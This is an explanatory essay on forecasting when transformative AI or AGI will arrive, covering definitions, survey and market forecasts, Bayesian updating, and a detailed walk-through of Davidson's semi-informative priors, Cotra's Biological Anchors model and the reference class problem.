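# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive: reference classes, anthropic arguments and causal models

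## What is an AI timeline forecast, and what kinds of argument support one?

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that AI will have reached a defined milestone by each future date. The milestone might be a system that can do nearly everything a human worker can, or one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Companies, governments and researchers use these forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare. *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, argues that a safety method that needs decades of theoretical work is of little use if such a system is five years away.

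Forecasters disagree about when transformative AI will arrive and about what could count as evidence for a date. Some reason from past technologies. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* reports that Nuño Sempere estimated a 30% chance of a "large and robust" discontinuity in AI from the rate at which earlier technologies had gone through disruption. Others base their forecasts on counts of years or researchers. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) starts from the nine years since researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. From that alone he infers a 50% chance of an equally important invention within the next nine years and a 25% chance within three. A third group extends a trend, such as the steady growth in the length of task that AI systems can finish on their own. A fourth models what drives progress,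 chiefly computing power and research effort, and calculates a date from the model.

A strict critic could reply that only the people with the model have made a forecast, since the rest cannot say what would have to change in the world for their date to change. That view is hard to find in print, but milder versions are easy to find. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked those who see a large risk of extinction from AI for a "modeled demonstration of the basic mechanics". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that there is no suitable set of past cases for estimating that risk. A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replying in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, takes them to reject using forecasts of rare or unique events in policy for any system that is not "purely physical". All of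 them were writing about extinction rather than dates, but the complaint largely applies to dates too. Even Alexander partly agrees with it. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he writes that the best way to predict how long a trend will last is to understand the process behind it, and he reserves counting years for cases of true ignorance.

### What the forecast is about

A forecast of when AI will arrive must specify what kind of AI it means. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often make this measurable by requiring something like a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, and some forecasts add "at no greater cost". The largest surveys of AI researchers use the term *high-level machine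 intelligence* (HLMI). Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, defined it as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models a narrower target, the *automated coder*, which could take over all the programming at a company trying to build AGI. Forecasters care about this target because it might speed up the research that leads to the others.

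In practice, people use these terms loosely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, uses "AGI" for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The company Anthropic forecasts "powerful AI", whose intellect equals or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes that definition more precise and gives reasons to doubt the date.

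| Milestone | Date | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" (Anthropic, March 2025) | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Redwood Research |
| AGI at the 99th percentile of skilled adults | "Plausible" by 2030; no median given | Shah and colleagues |
| AGI by Metaculus's own criteria (early 2026) | Median about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Transformative AI, in a model by the research group Epoch AI (March 2026) | Median about 2033 | Sarma and colleagues |
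| HLMI (researchers asked in 2023) | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Full automation of labour (same survey) | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

The dates in the table differ partly because the forecasts use different definitions. Metaculus has to settle its questions by tests that anyone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this sets a lower bar and so makes its dates earlier. But the forecasts also come from different people at different times, so we can't tell from the table alone how much the definitions matter.

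The effect of wording is easier to isolate in the survey, because the same population of researchers answered both questions in the same year. The question about "full automation of labour" was when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than people. A machine that beats human workers at every task would seem to meet that condition too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the researchers' aggregate forecast put it 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Either many respondents ignored the instructions, or the word "automation" led them to think about the question differently. Either possibility weakens the case for treating 2047 as a precise figure.

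Deployment does matter for other milestones. A laboratory might build a highly capable system years before firms reorganise around it. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. If transformative AI is defined by its effects, it comes at the end of that process, while AGI can exist inside one company. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Their review also finds that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different dates.

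### A distribution over dates

A single year conceals most of what a forecaster believes. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster divides her probability for some milestone like this:

- 20% that it arrives before 2030
- 30% that it arrives in the 2030s
- 20% that it arrives in the 2040s
- 30% that it arrives later than that, or never

This is a probability distribution over dates. Its median is the date by which the probabilities add up to 50%, here the end of 2039. Forecasters quote medians because an average date makes no sense when some of the probability is on "never". She gives one chance in five to the next three years, so her median does not mean that she expects nothing until 2039. Someone with the same median could give those years 2%, and the two would disagree sharply about how urgently to prepare. Published forecasts have the same structure. The researchers who gave HLMI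 a 50% chance by 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027.

Her distribution before she sees a piece of evidence is her *prior*, and her distribution afterwards is her *posterior*. She gets from one to the other with Bayes' theorem, multiplying each probability by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescaling so that the total is 100%. Suppose an AI system does something impressive in 2027, and she thinks the feat is three times as likely if the milestone comes before 2040 as if it comes later or not at all. The weights 20, 30, 20 and 30 become 60, 90, 20 and 30. Dividing by their sum, 200, gives 30%, 45%, 10% and 15%. If she spreads the 45% evenly over the 2030s, her median moves from the end of 2039 to the middle of 2034.

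The absence of a milestone is also evidence. If, under the original numbers, 2030 begins with no milestone and no other news, the first 20% is gone and the remaining 80 points rescale to 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. The median moves later, to about the start of 2045. Tom Davidson uses this kind of update in his semi-informative prior, a probability distribution for AGI, to account for the long record of failure to build it.

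One way to arrive at the 20% is to find a *reference class*, a set of cases to which the present case arguably belongs, and count the successes. If she had listed twenty technologies that researchers were openly trying to build, and four of them had arrived within three years, the *base rate* would be 4 in 20, or 20%. If she had instead counted only technologies that promised to change the whole economy, she might have found one success in twenty-five, or 4%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of class.

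The chapter *Forecasting* recommends using the average of three to five similar historical examples as a baseline. The examples can come from quite different categories, as long as the analogy is meaningful. With so few cases, though, swapping one for another can change the average a lot, and Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that any reference class is close enough.

Forecasting from similar past cases is called the *outside view*. The *inside view* starts from the details of the case itself, such as how many chips companies have ordered, what the newest systems can do, and how much of AI research the systems already carry out. Our forecaster might get a 20% chance of arrival before 2030 from the outside view and, after a month with the details, 40% from the inside view. She could pick one or average them, which with equal weights gives 30%. The textbook recommends a mixture like this when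 methods disagree. The outside view protects her from being misled by a persuasive story about why this time is different, but it also leaves her unable to notice if the story is true. That is a serious handicap when forecasting a technology that might automate its own development.

### Four kinds of evidence

The four approaches from the opening dispute differ in what they treat as evidence.

Some forecasts are based on what happened with comparable technologies. The forecaster uses facts about AI only to decide which technologies are comparable and to note how long AI researchers have already been trying. Once those are settled, even a sudden doubling in the newest AI system's ability would not change the forecast.

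Forecasts from our position use even less information: how many years a process has lasted, how many people have worked on it, or where we stand among everyone who will ever live. Some of these are anthropic arguments, which reason from the fact that we exist as observers at a particular place in a sequence. The term is unrelated to the company Anthropic. Alexander's nine-year figure is also a forecast from our position, because the only fact it uses about transformers is their age. He adds separately that the growing number of AI researchers should bring the next invention sooner.

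A trend forecast extrapolates from past measurements of the quantity of interest, or of something close to it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need for them. This *time horizon* doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and in December 2025 METR estimated it at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models. Three more doublings would bring it to about forty hours, a working week. That would happen in September 2027 if each doubling took seven months, or in December 2026 if each took four. The calculation requires the doublings to continue but doesn't require an explanation of why they happen. It also doesn't show how a week-long software task relates to AGI.

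Causal models combine measurements of the inputs to AI progress with a theory of how those inputs turn into ability. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with the abilities of a human brain, then works out when somebody could afford it, given falling prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. It gave a chance of more than 10% of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Two years later Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with predicting the current boom but no longer finds its central date plausible, and says the present discussion is about dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

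Cotra's model also shows that the four kinds of argument overlap. It uses the human brain as its point of comparison, and it extrapolates a trend by assuming that the price of computation will keep halving about every two and a half years. A critic who accepts only causal models is therefore also accepting many extrapolations.

In an April 2026 report, Sarma and colleagues classify the methods differently. (Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction, as they disclose at the start.) They describe four main methods, which are expert surveys, crowd forecasts and prediction markets, models centred on computing power, and trend extrapolation. They treat investment by large technology firms as a further, indirect signal. They don't include base rates from past technologies or anthropic arguments among the methods, which suggests that such arguments are now far from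 the centre of the field.

Two of the report's four methods collect opinions. A survey respondent who answers "2047" may have thought about electricity, extended a line on a chart or simply guessed, and the median doesn't show which. One of the report's main findings is that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, and that agreement among independent methods strengthens the signal. But these methods may not be fully independent. Survey respondents and Metaculus users can read the same charts and models, so some of the agreement may be one piece of evidence counted several times.

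The report also gives a reason for wanting causal models that has little to do with accuracy. In its example, an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns almost nothing about whether a given policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore ask for conditional forecasts, which state how the dates would move if, say, investment fell. A model of computing power and research effort can take a fall in investment as an input and produce a new date, but a count of past technologies or of years cannot. It is unclear whether to believe that date, since according to the same report nobody has yet systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's later one, in which AI speeds up AI research.

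## How is a history of past technologies turned into a probability for AI?

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to forecast AGI from the record of other technologies. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually considered the start of AI research. Once a year she hears how much effort and computing power have gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI, but never what the newest systems can do. Davidson asks what probability she should have given, in 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

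His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is 8%, and other inputs he finds plausible give anything from 1% to 18%. He uses the stricter definition of AGI, which requires it to do the work at no greater cost than a human. He chose 2036 because the head of Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and he wanted a comparable figure.

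### Laplace's rule of succession

The calculation starts from a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. A perfect record over three days hardly justifies certainty. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that before the first observation all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives a chance of (N+1)/(N+2) for the next sunrise, which is the success rate she would get by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to her record.

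The same rule covers an unbroken run of failures. After N of them, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N+2). If each calendar year of AI research is a trial, 64 had failed by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 was 1/67, and so on. The chance of sixteen more failures is therefore

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

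Davidson makes this calculation to show why the rule should be rejected. In 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people could have known that before the Dartmouth conference. The high starting estimate also inflates the later ones, because only the failures since 1956 lower it.

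The rule's second defect is that its answer changes with the length of a trial, even when nothing about AI changes. It gives an 83% chance of AGI in the first decade if a trial lasts two years, and 99% if a trial lasts a month.

### The four inputs

Davidson's solution is to treat Laplace's rule as one member of a family and to choose a better member. Four inputs pick it out:

- The *first-trial probability* is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures.
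- The number of *virtual successes* controls how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The *regime start-time* is the date from which failures count. Failures before it tell us very little about the chance of success afterwards.
- The *trial definition* fixes what one trial is, such as a calendar year or a certain increase in research effort.

Laplace's rule uses a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success, and the AGI calculation above also started the trials in 1956 and counted each calendar year as one trial. When someone chooses these inputs using common sense and reference classes, Davidson calls the resulting distribution over dates a semi-informative prior.

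Write the first-trial probability as 1/X and the number of virtual successes as v. After n failed trials, the chance of success on the next one is

1 / (X + n/v)

The formula uses a beta distribution for p in place of Laplace's assumption that all values of p are equally likely. We can think of this distribution as a tally that starts with v imaginary successes in vX imaginary trials, and each real failure adds one to the number of trials.

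To choose v, Davidson asks what size of update seems reasonable. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600, which seems far too large a drop, since fifty failures are not very surprising when the chance starts at 1/100. With ten virtual successes, the update seems too small, because even a hundred failures only lower the chance to 1/110. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly uses 1.

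With one virtual success the rest of the algebra is short. The next trial fails with probability (X−1+n)/(X+n), the one after it with probability (X+n)/(X+n+1), and so on. The fractions cancel as before, so the chance of no success in the next m trials is

(X−1+n) / (X−1+n+m)

If n is 0 and m is X−1, the expression equals one half. So with a first-trial probability of 1/300, someone in 1956 should have expected a median wait of 299 years. When n is much larger than X, the expression approaches n/(n+m), which is Gott's rule for predicting how long something will last from its age alone.

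Davidson's central choice is X = 300. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of another 16 without it is 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failed years, with 10 left through 2036. The chance of no AGI in those 10 years is then 369/379, which leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule would give 1 − 71/81, or about 12%. (Both figures are calculated here with the formula above and do not appear in Davidson's report.) Almost all of the drop from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from having fewer years left before 2036. Over a sixteen-year window, to the end of 2042, the formula gives 4.2% again. Six more years without success have little effect on the yearly odds because the formula starts from an expected wait of about three centuries.

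### Where the first-trial probability comes from

This input matters most, and Davidson acknowledges that his evidence for it is weak. He chose his four reference classes because he could extract a number from each, and he doesn't claim they are the most relevant.

He trusts one class more than the others: ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. If AGI were typical of them, 1/X would be about 1/76. But the list contains only successes, and AGI may be harder than most of them, so he draws three estimates from this class. The optimistic one is 1/50, which gives an even chance within about fifty years and is faster than the median on his list. The conservative one is 1/300, which gives a 25% chance within a century. His lower bound is 1/3000, because he thinks it unreasonable to give a serious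 field less than about a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims in a hundred years.

Past technologies that transformed work and society can be used to set an upper bound on the chance of AGI in a given year. AGI is only one of the things that might transform society, so its chance should be lower than the chance that something does. Davidson assumes that history contains two such transformations, and that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives a bound of 1/130 per year. It is a rough guide at best, because it rests on two cases that may not be comparable to AGI.

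Another reference class serves as a check on the method. It supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If the method gave each a generous chance of success, we would have to expect many transformations every decade. Davidson expects an average of fewer than 0.5 in ten years, so he caps the first-trial probability at 1/100. If he expected fewer than 0.25, the cap would be 1/300. He puts very little weight on the exact numbers.

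Of the four reference classes, notable mathematical conjectures have the best data. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long these conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year. But Davidson considers this class the least informative, because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

He combines the classes by judgement and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. If he had to pick one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He adds that someone could reasonably differ from his individual estimates by a factor of three or more in either direction. The table shows how much such differences matter, using calendar years, a 1956 start and one virtual success. The last column was again calculated for this report.

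| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of 1956 | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a helpful illustrated guide to the report, mistakenly gives 4% as his best guess for the first-trial probability, which is an input to that estimate. A first-trial probability of 4%, or 1/25, would have produced about 15% by 2036.

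The table also bears on the common sceptical argument that AGI must be a long way off because researchers have failed to build it for decades. Take someone whose first-trial probability was 1/1000. Sixty-four years of failure lower it only to 1/1064 for the next year. Her forecast for 2036 is low because she started with a low probability in 1956, before any of the failures. The failures lower an optimist's forecast more. With these settings, no first-trial probability, however high, gives more than 20% by 2036.

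The start date affects the forecast less than one might expect. One could argue for starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting all those years equally would reduce the forecast to about 0.2%, but it would treat a year in the Bronze Age as equal to 2019. When Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is then around 3%. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he attributes to a human brain, raises it to 4.8%. The late start makes a bigger difference with a first-trial probability of 1/100, raising the forecast from 8.9% to 12%.

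### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year may be a poor unit of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries a different trial, a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. He takes the idea from an economic model of research:

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Past progress makes further progress easier if the exponent φ is positive and harder if φ is negative. If φ is less than 1, as the history of research suggests, A grows as a fixed power of the total researcher-years. With φ = 0.5, for example, each 1% increase in total research improves the technology by about 2%. Davidson then assumes that every 1% improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

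He derives the first-trial probability for this new unit from the one for calendar years. The effective number of researchers in American research and development grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. He reasons that if AI research had grown at this normal pace, counting researchers should give the same forecast as counting years. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by about 11% a year over two decades, so one calendar year counts as roughly two and a half years of normal growth. The 64 failed years become about 159 trials, and the sixteen years to 2036 become about 40. With X = 300, the formula gives 1 − 458/498, or 8%, which matches his central estimate. The forecast doesn't rise by the full factor of two and a half because faster growth also means more failures so far.

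For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This definition requires more speculative assumptions. In one version, Davidson sets an exchange rate between research and computation. OpenAI had found that over seven years better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result in image recognition by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. Total research effort roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation. He gets a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

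Another version takes its limits from biology. Davidson assumes that AGI needs at least 10^21 operations, about enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while its developers remove the bugs. He gives an 80% chance that it needs no more than 10^41, an estimate of all the computation done by animal nervous systems during evolution. He spreads that 80% evenly over the twenty factors of ten between the limits, so each gets 4%. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2020, had already covered 2.7 of them without producing AGI, which raises the share of each remaining factor to about 4.5%. Under the low spending assumption, computation grows by another 3.3 factors of ten by 2036, which gives a 15% chance of AGI by then, while the high assumption adds 6.3 factors and gives 28%.

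Davidson averages four versions of this kind and both levels of spending, and arrives at 15%. His central estimates are therefore 4% for calendar years, 8% for researcher-years and 15% for computing power. The 15% is the least trustworthy as an outside view, because it uses biological estimates that Davidson concedes depart from the spirit of the report. Those estimates also make it similar to Cotra's Biological Anchors model, from which he borrowed some of the numbers.

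### Averaging over update rules

Each combination of values for the four inputs defines an *update rule*. Davidson doesn't think any one rule is correct, so he gives each a starting weight, then adjusts the weights according to how well each rule predicted the absence of AGI so far. Statisticians call the starting weights a *hyperprior*.

Suppose two rules with calendar-year trials have first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000, and each starts with a weight of 50%. The chance of getting through 64 years without AGI was 99/163, or 61%, under the first rule and 999/1063, or 94%, under the second. Multiplying the starting weights by these chances and rescaling gives new weights of 39% and 61%. The forecast for 2036 is then 39% of 8.9% plus 61% of 1.5%, or 4.4%. Without the reweighting it would have been 5.2%.

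Reweighting is necessary because without it the probabilities contradict each other. Suppose Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that a button is broken and never makes a sound, and a 50% chance that it makes a sound on half of all presses. If he never revises those weights, he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, and three silent presses in a row a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). But he also believes there is a 50% chance that the button will stay silent forever, so three silent presses must be at least 50% likely. Someone could therefore make money from him by offering the right bets.

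Davidson also puts some weight on AGI being impossible, which gives him another reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. Someone who started with a 20% probability that AGI was impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/10 would have had to raise that 20% to 67% by 2020, which seems an extreme reaction to 64 years of failure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it would rise only to 23%.

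These are the combinations behind his headline figures:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start-time | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
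| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Adding 30% of each central estimate (4%, 8% and 15%) gives 8.1%, which roughly reproduces his 8%. His full calculation gives 7.5%, which he rounds up. More than half of the total comes from the computing power estimate, which relies on the most speculative assumptions. He set all the weights by intuition.

Davidson built the ends of the 1% to 18% range by being cautious, or bold, about several inputs at once, and he regards both ends as quite extreme. The range has no stated chance of containing the true probability.

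### Is AI research a series of independent trials?

An obvious objection is that research accumulates, so successive years are not repeated trials with the same chance of success. AGI was surely less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, yet any of these rules gives the first year the highest probability when each calendar year counts as a trial.

Davidson agrees that the assumption is false but argues that it has little effect on the forecast. One remedy is to start counting later, once researchers have laid some groundwork. He also builds a model in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own semi-informative prior. To compare this model fairly with the original, he adjusts the inputs so that both give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years. AGI in the early decades then becomes much less likely, as it should, but the forecast for 2036 rises only from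 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. He gets similar results by simulating steps that researchers must complete in order.

In Appendix 12, he makes the more general case. He suggests ignoring the trials and looking only at the curve they produce, which spreads probability over the total effort that AGI might take. He expects that switching to another reasonable curve would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided the curve starts at the same height and we draw the same lesson from past failures. For instance, a flat curve that starts at 1/300 gives 5.3%.

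The argument holds up fairly well for someone who has been in isolation since 1956, but it depends on her not knowing how many steps remain. If she learned that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of attempts, even Laplace's generous rule would give each a 20% chance by 2036 and all three together less than 1%. Davidson calls his argument inconclusive and allows an exception for models that single out 2020 to 2036 as an unusually likely or unlikely period for AGI. He considers such models unreasonable from a position of deep uncertainty, but many people who expect AGI soon, and many who don't, hold that kind of view because of what they know about current systems.

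### Subjective inputs and the academic reviews

The objection that the inputs are subjective is harder to answer, and Davidson mostly accepts it. He writes that different people using his framework would reach different results, and he published an online tool so that they could try it. But the framework helps people find the source of a disagreement. If one person estimates 2% and another 12%, they can check whether they differ about how hard AGI looked in 1956, whether computing power drives progress, or when serious work began.

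Davidson argues that the method would not give a respectable probability to just anything, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone, because such cases call for different inputs. No serious field is trying to make the philosopher's stone, people have been failing to make it for much longer than they have been failing to build AGI, and most experts think it impossible, whereas human beings show that general intelligence can exist. This is a good answer for extreme cases but a weaker one for small differences. He admits that his judgements might not change if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet. He also had not tested the method on history, though he suggested that future work could collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important and check whether the method would have been well calibrated.

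Three academic reviews accompany the report. The economist Robin Hanson begins his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them, so readers have to dig for them. The published report came out three months later and lists its main inputs in the opening summary. However, the summary mentions only in a footnote that the 15% for computing power gives half its weight to a late start-time, which the main text explains much later.

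Reviewers proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions (such as immortality and cheap gold from lead), hard business problems, and the time between a technology's conception and its realisation (as with the computer, from Babbage to Turing). Davidson said he was not sure what numbers they would give. Ancient ambitions would presumably lower the estimate, perhaps by a lot. Their absence shows how much freedom he had in choosing his classes, though not that he chose them to get a particular answer.

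One reviewer called the report the most serious attempt of its kind he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He objected to its use of a single probability, which he argued hides the difference between a coin we know to be fair and one we know nothing about. He would have kept a set of weighted distributions and used them to choose the action with the least potential for regret.

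In his reply, Davidson agreed that this could change a decision and gave an example. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, and that not investing is worth 1 in either case. Of five equally plausible models, one implies that AGI is near. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, so someone who maximises expected value will not invest. But if AGI is near, she will be 2 worse off than if she had invested, while investing unnecessarily would leave her only 1 worse off. Someone who wants to limit her worst regret will therefore invest, and she needs information that is lost when everything is averaged into 8%.

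The same reviewer worried about changes that the model handles badly or not at all. Each breakthrough should change the chance of the next, and a hostile government or a war could change it too. Davidson's allowance for sequential steps addresses only part of this concern.

### The evidence that the prior leaves out

Davidson excludes anything about what AI systems can do or how they work, which rules out comparisons between AI and human abilities, the opinions of AI researchers, and estimates of how close we are to AGI. The calendar-year forecast is therefore unaffected by nearly everything that has changed the public debate since 2021, including the growth in METR's time horizon and the shift towards earlier dates in surveys and forecasting markets. The other two versions do account for larger budgets for researchers and computing power, but rerunning them today would require replacing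 their 2020 starting points and spending assumptions.

The exclusion also made the prior's forecasts for the few years after 2021 too high, because it left out the fact that existing systems were plainly not close to AGI. Davidson knew this and suggested correcting for it by calculating as if 2025 had already passed without AGI, which lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Now that 2025 has passed without AGI in his sense, 4.6% is the more relevant figure, at least with the inputs he chose in 2021.

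He meant such a number as a starting point. To get from 4.6% to an even chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, and to reach 25% she needs a ratio of about 7. Whether progress since 2021 is evidence that strong depends on how surprising it would be if AGI were still many decades away, which can't be determined from the record of past technologies. She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she started from the computing-power version, her forecast already takes some account of rapidly growing training runs, which are partly responsible for better systems.

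## Which past events should AI be compared with?

Before he could calculate anything, Davidson had to decide which past events AGI resembles. Philosophers call this difficulty the *reference class problem*, and it is much older than AI. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own base rate, and we can count the cases in every class perfectly and still not know which class to use.

Suppose a commuter wants to know how likely her train is to be late tomorrow, which will be a snowy Monday. She has records of 1,000 earlier trains, of which 100 (10%) were late. Of the 200 that ran on a Monday, 30 (15%) were late. Of the 20 that ran in snow, 8 (40%) were late. Only three ran on a snowy Monday, and one was late. All of these figures are correct, and tomorrow's train belongs to all four classes.

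Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that a forecaster can't avoid the reference class problem by treating a probability as her own degree of belief instead of a frequency, because every account of probability that can usefully guide our reasoning has its own version of the problem. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, applies the point to medicine. A doctor can call a patient's chance of recovery a degree of belief, but she still has to decide which facts should constrain it if, for example, most patients of his age recover and most patients with his other illness don't. Davidson's probabilities are also degrees of belief, so he faces the same problem.

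### Where base rates work well

The best evidence for the outside view comes from planning. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that people expect their own projects to go to plan even when they know that similar projects ran late. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* gives an example from Kahneman's later work with Dan Lovallo, in which a team must predict how long it will take to design an academic curriculum. The team can reason from the curriculum and the people designing it, or find out how long earlier teams took. The earlier teams' times include delays that people leave out of their plans.

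Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, found that big transport projects also usually cost more than forecast, and he turned the idea into a budgeting procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that a city expects a tunnel to cost $1 billion and has records of fifty completed tunnels. Twenty-five of them cost no more than 1.3 times their forecast, and forty cost no more than 1.6 times. The city should then budget $1.3 billion for an even chance of staying within budget, or $1.6 billion for an 80% chance, and it doesn't need to know what will go wrong to set either figure.

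This works because many tunnels have been finished, everyone agrees on what a tunnel is, and the next one will probably involve similar contractors and politicians. Nobody has a record of finished AGI projects. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, opens with someone's claim that we have to use the outside view to understand an AGI takeoff because no one has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if we had seen many takeoffs.

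### Four classes for AI

Sceptics often compare forecasts of imminent transformative AI with earlier predictions that failed. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) lists three. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading AI researcher, predicted in 2016 that AI would take over radiology by 2021. Many people in the car industry expected driverless cars to be widespread long before now. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September at the latest. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1%.

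A list of failures can't support a number that low. By Laplace's rule, it takes almost a thousand failures in a row to bring the chance of success on the next attempt down to 0.1%. Bouchard's estimate therefore has to rest almost entirely on his other reasons, which are mostly about the weaknesses of language models. The list also treats predictions that were somewhat early the same as predictions that were simply wrong. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That is the company's own figure and still below 90%, but Amodei's prediction now looks more early than wrong.

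Steven Byrnes, replying to Bouchard, instead compares the next approach to AI with language models. In 2018, language models of the present kind were the subject of a paper or two, and almost anyone would have called their next seven years of progress extremely unlikely. He concludes that Bouchard should be much less certain about how long the next approach will take. Bouchard answers that those seven years did not produce AGI. Both are right, and we can't estimate how often such progress leads to AGI from a reference class with one member.

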